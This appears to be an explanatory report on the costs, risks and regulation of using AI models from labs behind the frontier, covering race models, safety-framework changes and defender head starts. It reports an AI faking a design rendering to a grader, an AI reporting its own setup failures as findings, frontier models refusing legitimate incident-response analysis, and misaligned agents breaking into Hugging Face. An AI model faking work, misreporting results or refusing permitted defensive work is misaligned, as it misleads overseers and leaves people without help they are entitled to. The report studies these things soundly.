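Comparing accuracy alone leaves out costs. In Google's experiments, a team with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average, and a single agent took 7.2. Suppose a single agent costs $0.20 an invoice and gets 97% right, while a team costs $0.80 and gets 98% right. On 300 invoices, the team costs $180 more and avoids three errors, so it pays only if an error costs more than $60 to fix. The calculation should include review time, repairs and losses.

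A supplier may withdraw or replace a model during a trial. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before Kim and colleagues had run their last two sets of tasks, so those sets cover eight models instead of nine. This gap does little harm because it is disclosed, but an undisclosed substitution can ruin a comparison. Zapier labels one entry on its leaderboard as Claude Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as a fallback, so readers know that two models share the score. A firm can log which model handled each task and rerun the same 50 old invoices each week. A sudden change in the invoice results suggests that the supplier has altered something.

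**Graders can be fooled.** In the freelance tests, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a design, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. AI graders may also rate AI work too highly. When Ju and Aral had an AI rate the ads, it found no difference in image quality, although people had preferred the human pairs' images. An AI grader can sort a large number of results, but a person should open a random sample of the files, including some that the grader passed.

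When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Before a firm blames a lagging model for a poor result, it should read the raw logs of 20 or 30 failures and check that the model had the time, tools and information to succeed.

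## How a following lab's deployment affects others

If the wholesaler's agents pay a bill twice, the wholesaler bears most of the cost. If a criminal hijacks an agent and uses it to email malware to suppliers, the harm falls on people who never agreed to the trial. The wholesaler can limit that harm with narrow permissions and can stop the trial within minutes. A lab that publishes the weights of a new model has much less control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall published weights and that users can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

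Governments can stop a released model that runs on its developer's servers, but they can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security.

A firm that runs a model whose weights are already on the internet adds almost nothing to what criminals can do. The wider risks come mainly from the lab's decision to release the model and from how its rivals respond.

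### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI respond to each other. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

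Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The reasoning is simplest when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by L and chooses safety level s. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − L, so it could expect a payoff of about s − L. If it let the leader win, it could expect s × (1 − e). The leader is secure as long as the second team does no better by undercutting, so the highest safety level it can afford is

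leader's safety = L ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If the second team closes the gap to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. The leader wins in both cases, so a follower can raise the risk of disaster without overtaking the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. With m set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

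| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and m is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

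The trade-off between safety and speed fits today's market fairly well. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The assumption about information partly fits, because testers soon rank released models but outsiders know little about unreleased ones.

Of the race model's assumptions, the single prize fits following labs worst. In the model, the race ends when one team wins, and only the winner's safety matters. But a following lab can earn money without ever being first, and an unsafe AI system can do harm even if better ones came out before it. The model therefore leaves out the most direct risk from a following lab, which is that its own system causes harm.

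It also assumes that the leader responds only to the team in second place. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, most of the pressure on each frontier lab comes from the other frontier labs. A follower adds to that pressure mainly when it gets close to the front, as Meta did in October, while a wholesaler's trial with an older model adds practically none.

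### When a rival's release loosens the rules

Some developers' safety frameworks take their rivals' behaviour into account. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judged risk partly by comparison with other companies' models.

OpenAI's clause on other developers' releases is among the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It says it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would stay more protective than the other developer and announce the change publicly.

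The other clauses vary. Under its May 2025 framework, Anthropic could also use weaker safeguards, but said it would then press for US regulation. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a rival's open-weight release could in principle put a Meta model back below them. Google DeepMind deleted its broadest clause in September 2025 but kept one that allows it to relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

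*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks up to September 2026. By then, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had replaced the versions described above, but OpenAI's version with the competitor clause was still its latest. Anyone relying on a clause should check the current version.

The reasoning behind the clauses has some merit, because one more lab's safeguards may prevent little harm if anyone can already download a dangerous capability without safeguards. But Williams and colleagues point out that a lab would have to know how capable the rival's model is and that its safeguards are weaker, even though companies keep some safeguards secret. Even if the lab knew this, total risk could rise because more people would be using poorly protected models, or because someone could combine two models with different strengths.

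Small increases in risk also add up. If five labs in turn each relax a safeguard because doing so adds only 5% to the total risk, the total ends up 28% higher. A careless release by a lab well behind the leaders could therefore give all of them a reason to relax their own safeguards. The race model leaves out this influence of following labs.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of them made pausing depend on what competitors did. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3 of its policy, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

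Zhu measured the trend by tracing individual commitments from one version to the next. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If the 173 commitments that developers added are also counted as changes, the share falls to 48%.

Developers were also less open about weakenings. In their own accounts, they failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates research. Language models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that developers were less open about weakenings.

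None of this proves that competition caused the changes. A company may have learned that an old threshold was badly set, or changed the document without changing its practice. Where competition played a part, the other frontier labs are more likely to have mattered than the followers, for the reason given in the race model.

### The lag as time to prepare

A lag can also protect people by letting defenders use a frontier capability before everyone else has it. For example, Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos Preview for up to 136 days before GLM-5.3 made similar hacking capabilities widely available. They could use that time to find and fix flaws in their own software.

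Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines when giving defenders a head start works. The paper's model has three groups: defenders, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, and opportunists who would misuse an AI model only if it were easy to get. A lab can keep control of its AI model, give selected defenders access before releasing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

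Other delays matter besides the lag between release dates. An actor's *substitution time* is how long it takes to get an adequate alternative by any route, including theft, distillation or another company's release. Once defenders have the model, they need more time to turn it into working protection, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone has tested and installed a patch.

Some organisations can take much longer than others to start using the same model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening its hosted service, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run them. A small hospital may therefore need much longer than a state agency to use a model that both can download on the same day.

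Let d be the rate at which defenders put protection in place, a the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and w the length of the head start in years. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. Then

chance that protection comes first = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − exp(−(d + a) × w)).

Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for d and 0.95 for a, which mean that defenders take about five months on average and adversaries just over a year. With these values, a head start of 136 days gives defenders a 52% chance of being ready in time, and a full year gives them 70%. If defenders instead take two years on average and adversaries three months, a full year gives defenders only an 11% chance. That is about the most any head start could give them, so faster patching would help them far more than a longer head start.

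Withholding a model can favour adversaries over defenders. On Commey's values, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for a defender. Releasing the model would therefore raise the defender's chances of having such a model more than the adversary's. But it would also give the model to nearly all opportunists, who have few other ways to get one, so total harm could still rise.

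Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, continued control in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the probability that each policy is best. When Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions, the share for continued control varied between 8% and 32%. Nobody has yet measured the substitution times needed for the comparison.

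A following lab's model has already helped defenders at least once. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial frontier models refused to analyse the real attack commands because their safeguards treated the material as an attack. The response team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside providers. Nobody ran a matched comparison, so the case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows why a security team might want to have an open-weight model ready in advance.

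### What Anthropic's restraint can buy

In November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific security incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Better protection of the weights would also help outsiders, because stealing them is one way an adversary can get around a lab's restrictions.

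The training delay itself postpones dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research, which drives much of the progress toward those capabilities, continues during the six weeks.

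The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research could have more effect. Lifland predicts that if this policy stayed in place throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm either one.

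The pause on general release keeps new capabilities from ordinary customers and from following labs that would distill them. It also keeps them from defenders who are not among the selected partners.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the main argument for restraint by the leading labs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models become that capable could greatly reduce the risk. In the race model, a leader that is comfortably ahead can put more effort into safety than any other lab. Followers also learn from the leaders' models and methods, so slowing the frontier should slow them too.

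Caution may also spread through competition. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but the effect is plausible where a few companies compete for the same researchers.

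The opposing argument is that when a leader such as Anthropic holds back a new capability, customers will look for another supplier. If followers develop the capability before the leaders release it, the first firms to try it will use a following lab's model, perhaps with downloaded weights and nobody watching for misuse. Most followers also have lower safety grades. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

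Which argument is stronger depends largely on how long the restraint lasts. A six-week training delay is shorter than the 64 days by which even the closest recent open-weight flagship trailed at its release. Other frontier labs are also free to keep training, so the delay alone is very unlikely to put a follower in front. If the leading labs all paused general release for six months or more, a follower's model could become the best one that ordinary firms can get.

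Lifland would accept a much longer pause. He recommends that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to reach an agreement with China, and resume only if that fails, going as slowly as it can without losing its lead. The leading companies' offers to pause are more cautious. The Future of Life Institute notes that they would pause only if several well-resourced companies, including ones in the US and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. A long pause would probably need rules that bind lagging labs too.

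These arguments matter less for the invoice desk, which can use models already on sale.

### Which laws reach a following lab

Existing rules cover following labs unevenly. The computing and revenue thresholds in this table are those in the laws as enacted.

| Rules | Main duties | Following labs covered | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that sign the code keep a safety framework, review it yearly and send updates to the EU's AI Office | Labs that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including foreign ones. The strictest duties normally start above 10²⁵ training operations | The code is voluntary, and open models below the threshold have lighter duties |
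| California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety framework, and justify any material change within 30 days | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Models below the computing threshold. Smaller companies above it have lighter duties |
| China's 2023 Interim Measures | Duties on content, data, privacy, labelling and incidents, with security assessments for some services | Labs that offer services to the public in China, with open or closed models | Research, internal use and copies of the weights abroad |

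An efficient follower's model can fall below the computing thresholds used in AI regulation. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times a model's active parameters times its training tokens. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The EU can still classify a model below its threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

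Coverage doesn't guarantee that outsiders can see what a lab has changed. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 framework revision, although California's duty to justify material changes had taken effect in January. The EU code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, but that doesn't in itself let customers see them.

China's measures matter most for following labs because so many of them are Chinese. The measures would cover a public service that used Moonshot's agents, but not a trial of the same agents in Moonshot's own finance department. Chinese regulators can act against the public service, but they can't recall model weights that companies abroad have already downloaded.

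In the United States, a voluntary federal review of AI models mostly doesn't apply to following labs. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The review reportedly covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national-security risks, so it would exclude open-weight models. Smaller and open-source labs still worry that customers might come to prefer models that appear to have government approval.

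### Early failures as warnings

A trial with a following lab's model can also make other people safer. If a new arrangement has a dangerous flaw, it is better to find it with a model that can do limited damage than with the most capable one available. Suppose the wholesaler discovers that one agent can approve a payment another agent has already rejected. A larger firm could then fix the same flaw before giving a stronger model a budget of millions.

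A trial is useful only if the model is capable enough to fail in a relevant way. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to understand later risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. The best following labs are only months behind the leaders, so trials with their models should reveal many of the same problems, though a trial that finds no problems is weaker evidence than one that does.

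When a firm tries a new way of using AI agents with a following lab's model, the problems it finds are a useful warning only to firms that haven't yet adopted the same arrangement. Firms already using that arrangement with a frontier model may have found the problems first, so the trial adds most when the arrangement is new. The firm running the trial has little reason to publish its failures or its successes, so a trade association or insurer could collect reports and remove the firms' names.

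A useful report on a failure would give the model's exact version, the permissions the agents had, what went wrong, who noticed and how long that took. If the failure involved an attack that still works, the firm should tell the developer first and withhold the attack's wording until there is a fix. Old copies of an open-weight model will stay in use after the fix, so the report should also describe controls that don't depend on the model, such as phoning a supplier before changing its bank details.
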